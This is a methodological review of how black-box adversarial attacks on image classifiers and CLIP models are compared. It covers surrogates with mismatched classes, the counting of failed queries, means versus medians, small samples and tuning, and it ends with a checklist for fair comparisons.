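The controls don't show how the missing classes affected P-RGF in this second step. Between Case 1 and Case 2, SimBA gained 6.7 points and NES lost 3.8, so the missing classes could have lowered P-RGF's success rate by 6.8 points or raised it by 3.7, depending on which control is used. Averaged over all four victims, P-RGF's success rate follows the same pattern, falling from 96.7% to 92.4% and then barely changing, at 92.6%. This experiment is reasonable evidence that P-RGF does worse when its surrogates learn from other images, but it does not show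 that missing classes make the attack worse.

Case 1 is also an imperfect comparison for Case 2. Splitting the images gives each victim ten classes with 2,500 images per class, while splitting the classes gives it five classes with 5,000 images each. An untargeted attack on the five-class victim has only four possible wrong classes instead of nine.

### Success rates and query counts

CG-Attack's success rate, averaged over the four victims, was 100.0% in the closed-set test, 99.3% in Case 1 and 98.7% in Case 2. Feng and colleagues conclude that differences in images and classes "will not significantly degrade" what the attack gains from its surrogates. They report a 0.53% fall in success, but their results for Case 2 show a fall of 1.3 percentage points.

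The query counts are less favourable to that conclusion. The table compares CG-Attack with SignHunter, again averaged over the four victims.

| Test | CG-Attack, average queries | SignHunter, average queries | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same classes and images | 53 | 189 | 72% |
| Same classes, different images | 100 | 162 | 38% |
| Different classes | 121 | 149 | 19% |

CG-Attack's saving in queries over SignHunter shrank by about three quarters. This doesn't show in the success rates because both attacks almost always succeed within 10,000 queries. As with P-RGF, changing the images reduced the saving more than changing the classes afterwards did. But CG-Attack and SignHunter are different algorithms, so part of the change could come from how well each suits the new victims.

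### Ten ImageNet classes in two groups of five

Yin and colleagues made a similar split with ImageNet. They chose ten classes at random, then trained a surrogate on five of them and victims on the other five. This time SimBA did much worse than in the closed-set test. With low-frequency wave patterns as its directions, its success rate on VGG-16 fell from 98.3% to 21.4%. Its average over four victims fell from 93.8% to 32.2%, and the average for NES fell from 97.4% to 76.0%.

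The closed-set victims were public networks with 1,000 ImageNet classes, so an untargeted attack could succeed by causing any of 999 wrong answers. For a photograph of one dog breed, these included more than a hundred other breeds. The new victims had only four possible wrong answers for each image, probably none of them so similar to the correct one. The CIFAR-10 split also reduced the number of wrong answers, but only from nine to four, and other changes in that test may have outweighed the effect.

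CG-Attack's average success rate fell from 94.1% to 51.5% in the same two tests. The missing classes may not have caused this 43-point drop, because SimBA, which doesn't use a surrogate, dropped by 62 points.

These figures weaken the case for CG-Attack. On these five-class victims, SignHunter succeeded on at least 98.5% of images and Square Attack on 100%, so an attacker would have done better to ignore the surrogate and use either one. CG-Attack's success with disjoint classes on CIFAR-10's 32-by-32-pixel images evidently does not carry over to every larger classification task.

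### The same search with and without a surrogate

The most informative control is the same attack without its surrogate, because the victim, test images and search method stay the same. This comparison is easy with MCG, because its generator only supplies a starting perturbation for another attack. The next table gives average queries for Square Attack with and without this start, and the corresponding reduction for SignHunter. Each figure is an average over four victims.

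| Surrogate and victim | Square Attack alone | With MCG's start | Saving | Saving for SignHunter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, same classes | 249 | 44 | 82% | 55% |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 154 | 75 | 51% | 26% |
| ImageNet, same classes | 126 | 60 | 52% | 52% |
| Five ImageNet classes against five others | 350 | 297 | 15% | 2% |
| ImageNet against OpenImage | 219 | 157 | 28% | 20% |

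Square Attack succeeded on at least 99.5% of images on average in every row, with or without MCG's start, so failed attacks do not distort its query counts much. The savings are good evidence that a generator trained on one set of classes can help attack a victim with a different set. However, they are smaller than in the closed-set tests, and for SignHunter the benefit nearly disappears in the five-class split. On one victim, ResNet-18, MCG's start increased SignHunter's average from 142 queries to 161.

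The results against CIFAR-100 are the most encouraging. MCG's first perturbation fooled each of the four victims on more than half of the images. Square Attack also uses the full permitted perturbation from its first query, but needed a median of 15 to 24 queries. A learned perturbation was therefore much more effective than an arbitrary one of the same size. However, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have similar-looking images and closely related classes, such as CIFAR-10's truck and CIFAR-100's pickup truck.

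The fall from a 52% saving to 15% on ImageNet does not isolate the effect of missing classes, because the two surrogates were also trained on very different amounts of data. The closed-set surrogate was a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet, over a million photographs. The surrogate in the split test was trained on only five classes, or about 6,500 photographs. It would probably have been less useful even against a victim with the same five classes.

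Yin and colleagues also trained victims on ten randomly chosen classes from OpenImage, a large collection of labelled photographs, but they do not list the classes. They describe their open-set tests as having no overlap in output categories, but a surrogate with ImageNet's classes could easily have a counterpart for some of the ten. The saving was larger than in the five-class split, which could be due to those counterparts or to a surrogate trained on more varied images.

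### CLIP victims with food and household objects

Liu and colleagues kept their ImageNet-trained surrogates and attacked two CLIP models, one using Food101's class names and the other ObjectNet's. Without training on these datasets, the models had accuracies of 88.7% on Food101 and 77.4% on ObjectNet. The attacks were untargeted, with an l-infinity limit of 12/255.

DifAttack++ succeeded on every image, averaging 84 queries on Food101 and 213 on ObjectNet. These results are more relevant to a practical attacker than those from a split of CIFAR-10, because the surrogates were ordinary public networks and the victims were trained on much larger datasets.

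The three surrogates were Swin-V2-T, ConvNeXt-Base and ResNet-101. Liu and colleagues also used them in a closed-set test against EfficientNet-B3, which has ImageNet's classes, so that test can help readers interpret the CLIP results. Each cell gives the success rate and the average number of queries.

| Attack | EfficientNet-B3, ImageNet | CLIP, Food101 | CLIP, ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 98.0%, 1,419 | 100%, 157 | 86.5%, 2,636 |
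| NES | 95.5%, 2,185 | 100%, 614 | 96.5%, 1,665 |
| NATTACK | 99.0%, 1,390 | 100%, 342 | 100%, 554 |
| DifAttack | 100%, 605 | 100%, 132 | 100%, 239 |
| DifAttack++ | 100%, 225 | 100%, 84 | 100%, 213 |

DifAttack++ needed fewer queries against either CLIP victim than against EfficientNet-B3, although the surrogates had all of EfficientNet-B3's classes. Missing classes presumably did not help the attack. The Food101 victim was easier to fool with every attack in the table, including those without surrogates.

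A fairer test is whether the advantage over a surrogate-free attack shrank. NATTACK is probably the closest control, because DifAttack++ uses NATTACK's method of normalising the victim's scores. The earlier version, DifAttack, is easier to compare across the three columns because it always starts from the clean image. NATTACK needed 2.3 times as many queries as DifAttack on EfficientNet-B3, 2.6 times as many on Food101 and 2.3 times as many on ObjectNet.

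By this comparison, DifAttack kept its full advantage when the classes differed. This is the best evidence in these experiments that an attack can do so, but it depends on the control. DifAttack's advantage over SimBA was a factor of 2.3 on EfficientNet-B3, 1.2 on Food101 and 11 on ObjectNet.

DifAttack++, the newer version of DifAttack, used 63% fewer queries than DifAttack on EfficientNet-B3, but only 36% fewer on Food101 and 11% fewer on ObjectNet. The advantage shrank at least partly because DifAttack++ uses a transferred starting image only when the classes match.

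### Which shared classes remained

Liu and colleagues counted 131 ObjectNet classes that overlap with ImageNet and excluded them, but they apparently kept all four dishes that are in both Food101 and ImageNet.

Those dishes cannot explain the low query count. Suppose that they appeared in about 4% of the test images and that every attack on those images took just one query. The average for the other 96% would then have been

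(84 − 0.04 × 1) / 0.96 ≈ 87

queries instead of 84. Counting the three close pairs, such as hamburger and cheeseburger, would raise it only to about 90.

Liu and colleagues do not say whether their ObjectNet exclusion removed the 131 classes only from the test photographs or also from the CLIP model's label list. If the names stayed on the list, every photograph had a source class that the surrogates lacked, but an attack could still succeed by making the CLIP model assign the photograph to a class that they knew.

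### Large changes with no missing class

Shen and colleagues ran an open-set test of the Dispersed Sampling Attack and other label-only attacks in which they changed only the training images. Their results therefore show how much performance can change when no class is missing. The table covers two of their four ImageNet victims, with at most 4,000 queries and an l2 limit of 16.38. QEBA-I is a label-only attack that draws its directions from a smaller space built with surrogates.

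| Attack | DenseNet-121, shared images | DenseNet-121, separate halves | Inception-ResNet-v2, shared images | Inception-ResNet-v2, separate halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersed Sampling Attack | 99.3%, 86 | 96.1%, 356 | 99.1%, 91 | 99.1%, 94 |
| Boundary Attack with ODS | 97.0%, 1,110 | 86.0%, 1,957 | 95.2%, 1,403 | 97.5%, 1,151 |
| QEBA-I | 22.3%, 3,308 | 29.1%, 3,068 | 9.9%, 3,704 | 36.8%, 2,865 |

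Separating the images made the Boundary Attack with ODS worse on one victim and better on the other. The Dispersed Sampling Attack needed four times as many queries on DenseNet-121 but hardly any more on Inception-ResNet-v2. QEBA-I's success rate rose by 27 percentage points on Inception-ResNet-v2 and by 30 on a third victim, Inception-v3.

Shen and colleagues attribute QEBA-I's improvement to the victim's smaller training set, which they say made the victim easier to attack. This is plausible, but every attack in their ImageNet comparison uses surrogates, so no control separates the effect of a weaker victim from the effect of a change in the surrogates. Missing classes did not cause the improvement, so a change of 20 or 30 points in a class-split experiment could also come entirely from the training images.

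The victim's architecture also affects the success rate. In another test, the victims were trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger dataset, but had the same 1,000 output classes as the surrogates. The Dispersed Sampling Attack succeeded on 99.6% of images against MobileViTv2 and 81.0% against Swin v2.

Only the tests on commercial services may have involved different classes. With an l2 limit and up to 1,000 queries per image, the attack succeeded on 18 of 20 photographs against the services from Amazon, Microsoft and Baidu, and on all 20 against Tencent's. A result of 18 out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate of about 68% to 99%. The photographs came from ImageNet, so the surrogates had the source class for each one.

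### Five outputs on each side

P-RGF and Subspace Attack need the surrogate's loss for the source class. In Case 2 of Feng and colleagues, the surrogates had no such class, yet both attacks appear in the results. The main paper states that the attacks ran on their authors' code but does not explain which surrogate class replaced the missing one. The code could have handled this in at least three ways:

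- **Matching numbers.** If both models number their classes from 0 to 4, the code runs without an error. A photograph that the victim calls class 2, "horse", might then use the surrogate's class 2, "bird".
- **Unused outputs.** The programmer might have kept all ten CIFAR-10 outputs in every model. The surrogate then has an output for "horse", but training has only ever lowered its score, because no training image was a horse.
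- **The surrogate's own answer.** The attacker might have used the class the surrogate predicts for the photograph, such as "deer" for a horse.

Matching class numbers tests a programming mistake that a real attacker could avoid, while using the surrogate's answer tests a sensible substitute. If Feng and colleagues matched class numbers, P-RGF's 93.6% rate on DenseNet is weak evidence of how well a careful attacker could do. They could have matched them and still got this high rate, because P-RGF can reverse a bad surrogate gradient or give it no weight.

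Two steps of MCG look up classes. In the test against CIFAR-100, looking up a class by its number would cause an error for about 90% of the images, so Yin and colleagues must have used another rule or left out these steps.

This problem does not affect CG-Attack's results or the CLIP comparison, because none of those attacks looks up a surrogate class while attacking the victim.

Researchers could check existing code by shuffling the numbers assigned to the surrogate's classes and running the attack again. If the results change by more than random variation, the code was relying on matching class numbers between the surrogate and the victim, even though the same number refers to different classes in the two models.

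### An experiment that isolates the missing classes

To measure the effect of missing classes, researchers should keep the victim and test images fixed and change only the surrogate's classes. For example, they could divide 100 ImageNet classes at random into two groups, X and Y, and train the victim on X. They would then train one surrogate on X and another on Y, with the same architecture, number of classes and number of images. Neither surrogate should be trained on any of the victim's training images, because the surrogate for X could then benefit from shared images as well as shared classes.

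One difference would remain. The classes in Y might simply teach a network more useful features than those in X, so the surrogate trained on Y could be better or worse for reasons unrelated to the mismatch. A second victim, trained on Y, solves this problem. Each surrogate then has the right classes for one victim and the wrong classes for the other. The average query counts might look like this (the numbers are invented):

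| Surrogate | Victim trained on X | Victim trained on Y |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on X | 100 | 300 |
| Trained on Y | 180 | 200 |

Comparing surrogates within each column shows that missing classes raise the number of queries by 80% for the first victim and 50% for the second. Most of the published tests instead keep the same surrogate and change the victim. Doing that here with the first surrogate would overstate the effect of missing classes, because queries rise from 100 to 300 partly because the second victim is harder to attack even for a surrogate with the right classes.

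To combine the two, let Q(S, V) be the average number of queries with a surrogate trained on group S and a victim trained on group V. Assume that log Q is the sum of the victim's difficulty, a term for the surrogate's quality, and a penalty m that applies only when the groups differ. Then

m = ½ [log Q(Y, X) + log Q(X, Y) − log Q(X, X) − log Q(Y, Y)]

Each victim and each surrogate appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the victims' difficulty and the surrogates' quality cancel out. In the example, m is ½ log 2.7, so missing classes multiply the number of queries by about 1.64.

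Running the same attack without a surrogate on both victims would show whether the mismatched surrogate still helps. If the attack without a surrogate took 170 queries on the first victim, the surrogate trained on Y would be worse than none, even though it needed only 80% more queries than the matching surrogate.

This would not require much more work than the existing experiments. Feng and colleagues already split CIFAR-10 by images in one test and by classes in another. Applying both splits at once would give the surrogates and the victims 2,500 training images per class each, enough to train both kinds of surrogate for both victims. Tashiro and colleagues came close to the first half of this design when they tested ODS on one victim with different surrogates, but those surrogates also differed in architecture and amount of training data.

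The result would depend on which classes go into each group. The mismatch is mild if X and Y contain different dog breeds, but a split between animals and vehicles would be harder, so researchers would need to test several random splits and some deliberate ones. They should also test targeted attacks, because all the class-split tests of CG-Attack and MCG, and the CLIP tests of DifAttack++, were untargeted. With surrogates trained on half of the victim's classes, they could report separate results for attacks where the surrogate lacks the source class, the target class or both.

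## How to read comparisons between attack methods

An attack's rank depends on which other attacks it is compared with and how the researchers count queries, even when the victim and the test images stay the same. Liu and colleagues tested DifAttack++ on ImageNet classifiers, CLIP models and the Imagga tagging service, and compared it with different attacks each time.

| Attack | ImageNet victims | CLIP victims | Imagga |
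|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA, SignHunter, NATTACK, DifAttack | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NES | Yes | Yes | No |
| GFCS, MCG with Square Attack | Yes | No | Untargeted only |
| P-RGF, Subspace Attack, BASES | Yes | No | No |
| CG-Attack | Results copied from its own paper | No | No |
| Square Attack alone, attacks with ODS | No | No | No |

On the CLIP victims, the DifAttack++ paper compared its attack only with those it considered applicable when the surrogates may lack the victim's classes: DifAttack and four attacks that use no surrogates. DifAttack++ beat all five, so its autoencoder works better than those four query-only searches. But an attacker who has ImageNet surrogates learns little about the best way to use them, because DifAttack was the only other attack tested that used them.

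Two of the missing attacks could have run unchanged. SimBA with ODS directions needs a surrogate but no particular class, so it would have been the simplest comparison using the same resources. Square Attack needs no surrogate. Liu and colleagues list it among the attacks that work when the victim's training set is unknown, and they paired it with MCG partly because it led a public ranking of black-box attacks.

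Square Attack would probably have been a strong competitor. In untargeted attacks on four modern ImageNet networks, MCG with Square Attack averaged 335 queries, while DifAttack averaged 599. DifAttack starts from the clean image, as DifAttack++ does on CLIP victims. MCG had the advantage of matching classes in that test, so the result doesn't show that Square Attack alone would have won on Food101, but it does make Square Attack's absence from the comparison important.

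Some attacks are missing from comparisons for practical reasons, so their absence is not evidence that they are weak. Liu and colleagues copied CG-Attack's ImageNet results because they had neither its code nor its trained models, which probably also explains why it is missing from the CLIP tests. They also name CG-Attack as a competitor on Imagga but give no result. Lord and colleagues left out TREMBA because its published form works only with an l-infinity limit and their tests used an l2 limit. They gave no four-surrogate result for LeBA, which updates its surrogate during the attack, because it accepts only one surrogate.

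### Attacks that cannot run and attacks that run badly

An attack cannot run if one of its steps has no defined result. For example, P-RGF cannot compute its surrogate gradient for paella from an ImageNet network, which has no paella class. Readers can establish this from the formula alone, but only an experiment can show whether an attack that does run uses many queries or often fails.

A small change can often make an attack run when the surrogate and victim have different classes. For example, P-RGF could use the class the surrogate predicts, such as "soup bowl" for a photograph of pho, and GFCS could skip its loss gradients and start with ODS. A comparison table that omits these modified versions gives no evidence of how well they work.

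Counting every undefined case as a failure would also mislead. If only four of Food101's dishes have a matching ImageNet class, the published P-RGF could attack only about 4% of the photographs. A 4% success rate would measure the overlap between the two class lists, not how well the search works. Researchers could instead report the share of images on which the published attack can run, its success rate on those images, and the results of a version modified to run on every image.

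For the targeted test on Imagga, Liu and colleagues' table has no entry for GFCS or for MCG with Square Attack, because both need the target class among the surrogates' outputs. The photographs came from ImageNet, so some of the target labels may have had a counterpart in the surrogates. Liu and colleagues do not report how many did, and the blank entries do not distinguish photographs whose target label had a counterpart from those whose label did not.

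### Counting the queries spent on failures

Suppose an attack may use at most B queries per image, and let q be the average number of queries over successful attacks only. Some papers report q. Others count each failure as B queries and report

A = ASR · q + (1 − ASR) · B

The two averages can differ greatly. Feng and colleagues average over successes only. On VGG-16 with ImageNet's classes, they give CG-Attack a success rate of 99.4% and an average of 77.3 queries. With a budget of 10,000, the formula turns this into

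0.994 × 77.3 + 0.006 × 10,000 ≈ 137

and 137 is the figure that Liu and colleagues print for the same result. The formula also reproduces their figures for the other three victims, so they evidently count failures as the full budget. Averaged over the four victims, CG-Attack goes from 140 queries to 238 with no change to the attack.

The effect is larger on Imagga, where attacks fail more often. The budget was 500 queries, and an untargeted attack had to remove all three of the original top labels. Liu and colleagues do not give the number of photographs, but 30 is the smallest number that fits all seven of their untargeted success rates. Assuming there were 30, the formula gives the average for successful attacks.

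| Attack on Imagga, untargeted | Successes out of 30 | Published average | Average over successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DifAttack++ | 26 | 92.1 | 29 |
| DifAttack | 24 | 132.2 | 40 |
| NATTACK | 23 | 192.1 | 98 |
| MCG with Square Attack | 22 | 134.1 | 1 |
| SignHunter | 21 | 186.3 | 52 |
| GFCS | 21 | 198.3 | 69 |
| SimBA | 18 | 291.6 | 153 |

For MCG with Square Attack, the eight failures, each counted as 500 queries, contribute 8 × 500 / 30 = 133.3 to the published average of 134.1, so nearly all of its successes must have come on the first query. DifAttack++ has a published average about a third lower, but it seems to need far more queries when both attacks succeed.

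The last column is not a fair ranking either, because each attack succeeded on a different set of photographs. DifAttack++ succeeded on four more, and if those were difficult, they raised its average. The published average includes all the queries of an attacker who uses the full budget on every failure, but an attacker can also give up early. Allowing for rounding, an average of 134.1 means that the 22 successes took at most 24 queries in total, so none took more than three. An attacker who stopped after three queries on each photograph would have kept all 22 successes and used at most 48 queries in total, instead of about 4,000. The attacker could then have tried DifAttack++ on the remaining eight photographs.

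Square Attack made almost 500 further queries on each of those eight photographs without success, which is odd because SignHunter and NATTACK typically needed dozens of queries when they succeeded. The photographs may have been unusually hard to attack, or its search may have worked poorly with this service's changing list of labels. A graph of successes against queries would have made the pattern visible. Lord and colleagues publish such graphs for all the attacks they compare.

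Comparing averages from two papers is riskier still, because the papers may treat failed attacks differently. On Imagga, Feng and colleagues report an average of 75.7 queries for CG-Attack, which succeeded on 17 of 20 photographs. That average leaves out the three failures, whereas the average of 92.1 for DifAttack++ counts each failure as 500 queries. Counting failures this way for both methods gives 139 for CG-Attack and 92.1 for DifAttack++, while leaving them out gives 76 and 29. DifAttack++ has the lower average either way, though the photographs differed and the service may have changed between the tests.

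### Means and medians

Most attacks succeed quickly on many images and need thousands of queries on a few, so a handful of images can dominate the mean query count. Lord and colleagues report only medians for this reason. Choosing the mean or the median can reverse a ranking. In an untargeted test by Feng and colleagues on a CIFAR-10 ResNet, Subspace Attack succeeded on 93.0% of images and P-RGF on 92.2%. Subspace Attack had a lower median than P-RGF (12 queries against 62) but a higher mean (302 against 122).

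The mean query count is more useful to an attacker who pays for queries on thousands of images, since it determines the total bill. The median better describes what to expect for a single image. If an attack succeeds on more than half of the images, its median over all images also doesn't depend on how many queries are counted for each failure. On Imagga, the median for MCG with Square Attack would be one query.

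### What thirty photographs can show

DifAttack++ succeeded on 26 of 30 photographs and MCG with Square Attack on 22, a difference of 13 percentage points. The true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 96% for DifAttack++ and from about 54% to 88% for MCG with Square Attack. If the two samples were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would be about −7 to +33 points. Two equally good attacks would differ by at least four successes about a quarter of the time.

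The attacks were probably tested on the same photographs, which makes the comparison more precise. In the best case for DifAttack++, it succeeded on every photograph where MCG did and on four more. But if the two attacks were equally likely to succeed, four photographs on which only one attack succeeded would all go to the same attack one time in eight. The result is weak evidence that DifAttack++ succeeds more often. A test with independent samples would need about 140 photographs per attack to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size.

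The attacks ranked differently in the earlier Imagga test, which is another reason for caution. Feng and colleagues found that SimBA succeeded on 70% of 20 photographs, and SignHunter and NATTACK on 50% each. In the later test, SimBA came last at 60%, behind SignHunter at 70% and NATTACK at 76.7%. Samples this small can easily produce both orders by chance.

The targeted results are harder to interpret. Four of the five success rates match a whole number of successes out of 22 photographs, but NATTACK's 38.2% does not, because 8 out of 22 is 36.4% and 9 out of 22 is 40.9%. Either the attacks used different numbers of photographs or one figure is wrong.

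The target was also easy to reach, because Liu and colleagues chose the label that Imagga ranked second for the unaltered photograph. The attacker only had to reverse the order of the top two labels. An untargeted attack on the top label often does the same thing. SimBA's successful attacks averaged about 31 queries when they only had to remove the top label, compared with 153 when they had to remove three. DifAttack++'s 72.7% success rate is therefore weak evidence of how often it could make a service assign an unrelated label, such as "school bus" for a photograph of paella.

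A larger sample removes most of this uncertainty. Lord and colleagues used the same 2,000 images for every attack on a victim and estimated the error of each median by repeatedly resampling the results. Small differences in success rate still deserve little weight. On VGG-16, for example, GFCS succeeded on 99.90% of images and SimBA-ODS on 99.65%, a difference of five images.

### Step sizes and other settings

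The settings of a competing attack can matter more than its design. Lord and colleagues increased the step length of SimBA-ODS from its usual 0.2 to 2.0 and changed nothing else. With ResNet-152 as the only surrogate, the median number of queries fell from 117 to 15 on VGG-16 and from 275 to 36 on Inception-v3. The success rate on Inception-v3 also rose from 95.1% to 98.5%.

GFCS needs a median of six queries on VGG-16, which makes it look almost 20 times as efficient as the default SimBA-ODS, but only 2.5 times as efficient as the better-tuned version. The default was not necessarily a bad choice, because its short steps suit tests that also reward small perturbations, as the original ODS tests did. Lord's test counts only queries, provided the perturbation stays within the limit.

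Similarly, most of the apparent benefit of ODS-RGF over P-RGF came from different default settings. ODS-RGF uses the same gradient estimation as P-RGF but draws its directions with ODS. When Lord and colleagues ran P-RGF with the ODS-RGF settings, its median on VGG-16 fell from 128 queries to 48, close to the 44 for ODS-RGF. On ResNet-50 it fell from 62 to 16, about half the 33 for ODS-RGF.

Researchers often tune their own attack more carefully than its rivals. Liu and colleagues searched a grid of values for the size of the random noise in DifAttack++, but ran the competing attacks from published code. This is common practice, but default settings come from tests where the surrogate and victim have the same classes. When the surrogate's directions are less useful, a different step length may work best. Researchers can find it on a separate set of images, as Lord and colleagues did for GFCS,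 but a real attacker who tunes an attack on the victim uses extra queries to do so.

### Square Attack under two perturbation limits

The ranking can also depend on which norm limits the perturbation. The original tests of ODS compared ODS-RGF, which used four surrogates, with Square Attack, which used none, against a ResNet-50 victim. Each entry gives the success rate and the average number of queries.

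| Limit and goal | Square Attack | ODS-RGF |
|---|---|---|
| l2 limit of 5, untargeted | 99.7%, 647 | 100%, 144 |
| l2 limit of 5, targeted | 96.7%, 11,647 | 99.0%, 1,285 |
| l-infinity limit of 0.05, untargeted | 100%, 60 | 100%, 78 |
| l-infinity limit of 0.05, targeted | 100%, 2,317 | 97.7%, 1,242 |

In untargeted attacks, Square Attack needed 4.5 times as many queries as ODS-RGF under the l2 limit, but fewer under the l-infinity limit. One likely reason is that an l-infinity attack can push every value to the edge of its permitted range. The sign of each gradient component then matters more than its size, so an accurate gradient estimate helps less. Square Attack makes these extreme changes directly.

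The l∞ limit of 0.05 also allows a larger overall change than the l2 limit of 5. Changing each of an image's 150,528 values by 0.05 gives an l2 norm of about 19.4, nearly four times the l2 limit. Square Attack therefore needs 60 queries instead of 647 under the l∞ limit partly because that limit is looser.

The last row shows how norms and query counting interact. Targeted attacks could use up to 60,000 queries, and ODS-RGF failed on seven of 300 images. Counted at the full budget, those failures alone would add 1,400 queries to the average. The published average is only 1,242, so it must leave them out. Including them raises it to about 2,600, which is higher than Square Attack's 2,317. In general, an average below (1 − ASR)·B cannot count failures as the full budget.

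Two attacks held to the same limit can also differ in how visible their changes are. Liu and colleagues found that images from MCG with Square Attack had conspicuous coloured blocks and stripes, while those from DifAttack++ looked closer to the originals. They also report a peak signal-to-noise ratio, where higher means more similar to the original, of 24.96 decibels for MCG with Square Attack and 27.51 for DifAttack++. If no value changes by more than 12 steps in 255, the standard formula cannot give less than about 26.5 decibels, so a comparison that includes 24.96 must use another limit or another version of the formula.

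### Giving every attack the same surrogates

ODS-RGF used four surrogates and Square Attack used none, so the test did not show which attack makes better use of a surrogate. Suya and colleagues repeated the targeted l-infinity comparison and gave Square Attack the same four. Their attacker first runs a transfer attack on the surrogates and sends the result to the victim. If it fails, Square Attack continues from that result. This simple combination succeeded on every image with an average of 117 queries, compared with 2,317 for Square Attack alone and 1,242 for ODS-RGF. The general idea of combining transfer and query attacks was published before ODS-RGF.

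All these models had the same classes, and the transfer attack needs a surrogate output for the target. When the surrogate lacks that output, the attacker could instead push an image away from the surrogate's own prediction and start Square Attack from the result. In a targeted attack, the attacker could push the image towards a proxy class or an example image. Any of these would be a more informative baseline for DifAttack++ than SimBA or NES, because the attacker would have the same surrogates that DifAttack++ uses.

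Suya and colleagues recommend comparing attacks under the same assumptions about whether the attacker can query the victim, what the victim returns, how closely the attacker's data resemble the victim's, and how much data the attacker has. Their survey lists only one attack that uses all the class scores and data that partly overlap with the victim's. That attack trains a generator to improve Square Attack, as MCG does. The closest existing rival to DifAttack++ in this setting is therefore missing from the CLIP tests.

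Readers can easily overlook how much an attack's success depends on what the victim returns. Suya and colleagues report that the best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time within 10,000 queries, in a setting where attacks that use all class scores almost always succeed. Their version of Square Attack, adapted to use only the top label and its score, reached just over 30%. Tagging services return a limited list of labels, so an attack designed for complete scores may have no score to guide it when the target label drops off the list.

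They also advise testing harder cases, because nearly every attack succeeds against an ordinary classifier. On Food101, five of the six attacks in the CLIP test succeeded on every image, so those five can be compared only by query count.

Attacks can rank differently in harder cases. Liu and colleagues tested attacks on ImageNet victims with four defences. MCG with Square Attack did better than DifAttack++ against adversarial training (70.5% to 66.0%) and against a defence that cleans images with a diffusion model (65.5% to 48.0%). DifAttack++ did better against the other two (77.5% to 72.0% and 48.0% to 10.0%). The paper gives averages of 57.8% for DifAttack++ and 49.2% for MCG with Square Attack, and describes DifAttack++ as the only attack above 50%. But the four figures for each attack average 59.9% and 54.5%, so both are above 50% and the gap is 5.4 points, not 8.6.

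### Common settings and running time

A shared benchmark prevents some of these problems. Wang and colleagues ran transfer attacks with the same 1,000 images, the same ResNet-50 surrogate and the same perturbation limit, and compared each attack only with others of the same general type. Some newer attacks did no better than older ones. MI-FGSM, a 2018 attack that adds momentum to repeated gradient steps, had an average success rate of 38.3% over thirteen test models. Two later attacks, AI-FGTM and VA-I-FGSM, averaged 36.3% and 32.3%.

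Using the same settings for every attack can still favour some of them. The benchmark allows ten steps for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones. Suya and colleagues object to comparing attacks after a fixed number of steps, because a step can take much longer in one attack than in another and some attacks improve slowly. In their targeted tests, the MIDI-FGSM attack succeeded on fewer than 20% of images after the usual 40 steps but on nearly 80% when it ran for longer. Even the longer run took less time than 40 steps of another attack, Admix-FGSM.

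More attack steps don't always help. On an adversarially trained victim, one attack's success peaked after about ten steps, although the loss on the surrogates kept improving. An attacker who cannot query the victim cannot detect that peak. A missing class could make the surrogate's loss an even poorer guide to success on the victim, but the benchmark by Wang and colleagues doesn't test this because all its networks have ImageNet's classes.

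### What a fair comparison must state

A reader needs the following facts to judge a comparison between attacks on a victim with different classes:

- which source and target classes the surrogates lack, with separate results for the images affected
- which relevant attacks the researchers left out, and whether the obstacle was an undefined step, a different norm or missing code
- what each attacker has, including surrogates, training images, class names and the form of the victim's replies
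- how the attack would perform without its surrogates, and how a simple attack would perform with them
- the norm and size of the perturbation limit, and how the researchers chose the settings of every attack, not only their own
- the query budget, whether the average includes failures, and the median or a full graph of successes against queries
- the queries and computing time spent before the first attack, for example on a correspondence matrix, a generator or tuning
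- the number of images, how the researchers chose them, whether every attack used the same ones, and the uncertainty in the results
- the exact condition for success and, in targeted attacks, the rule for choosing the target
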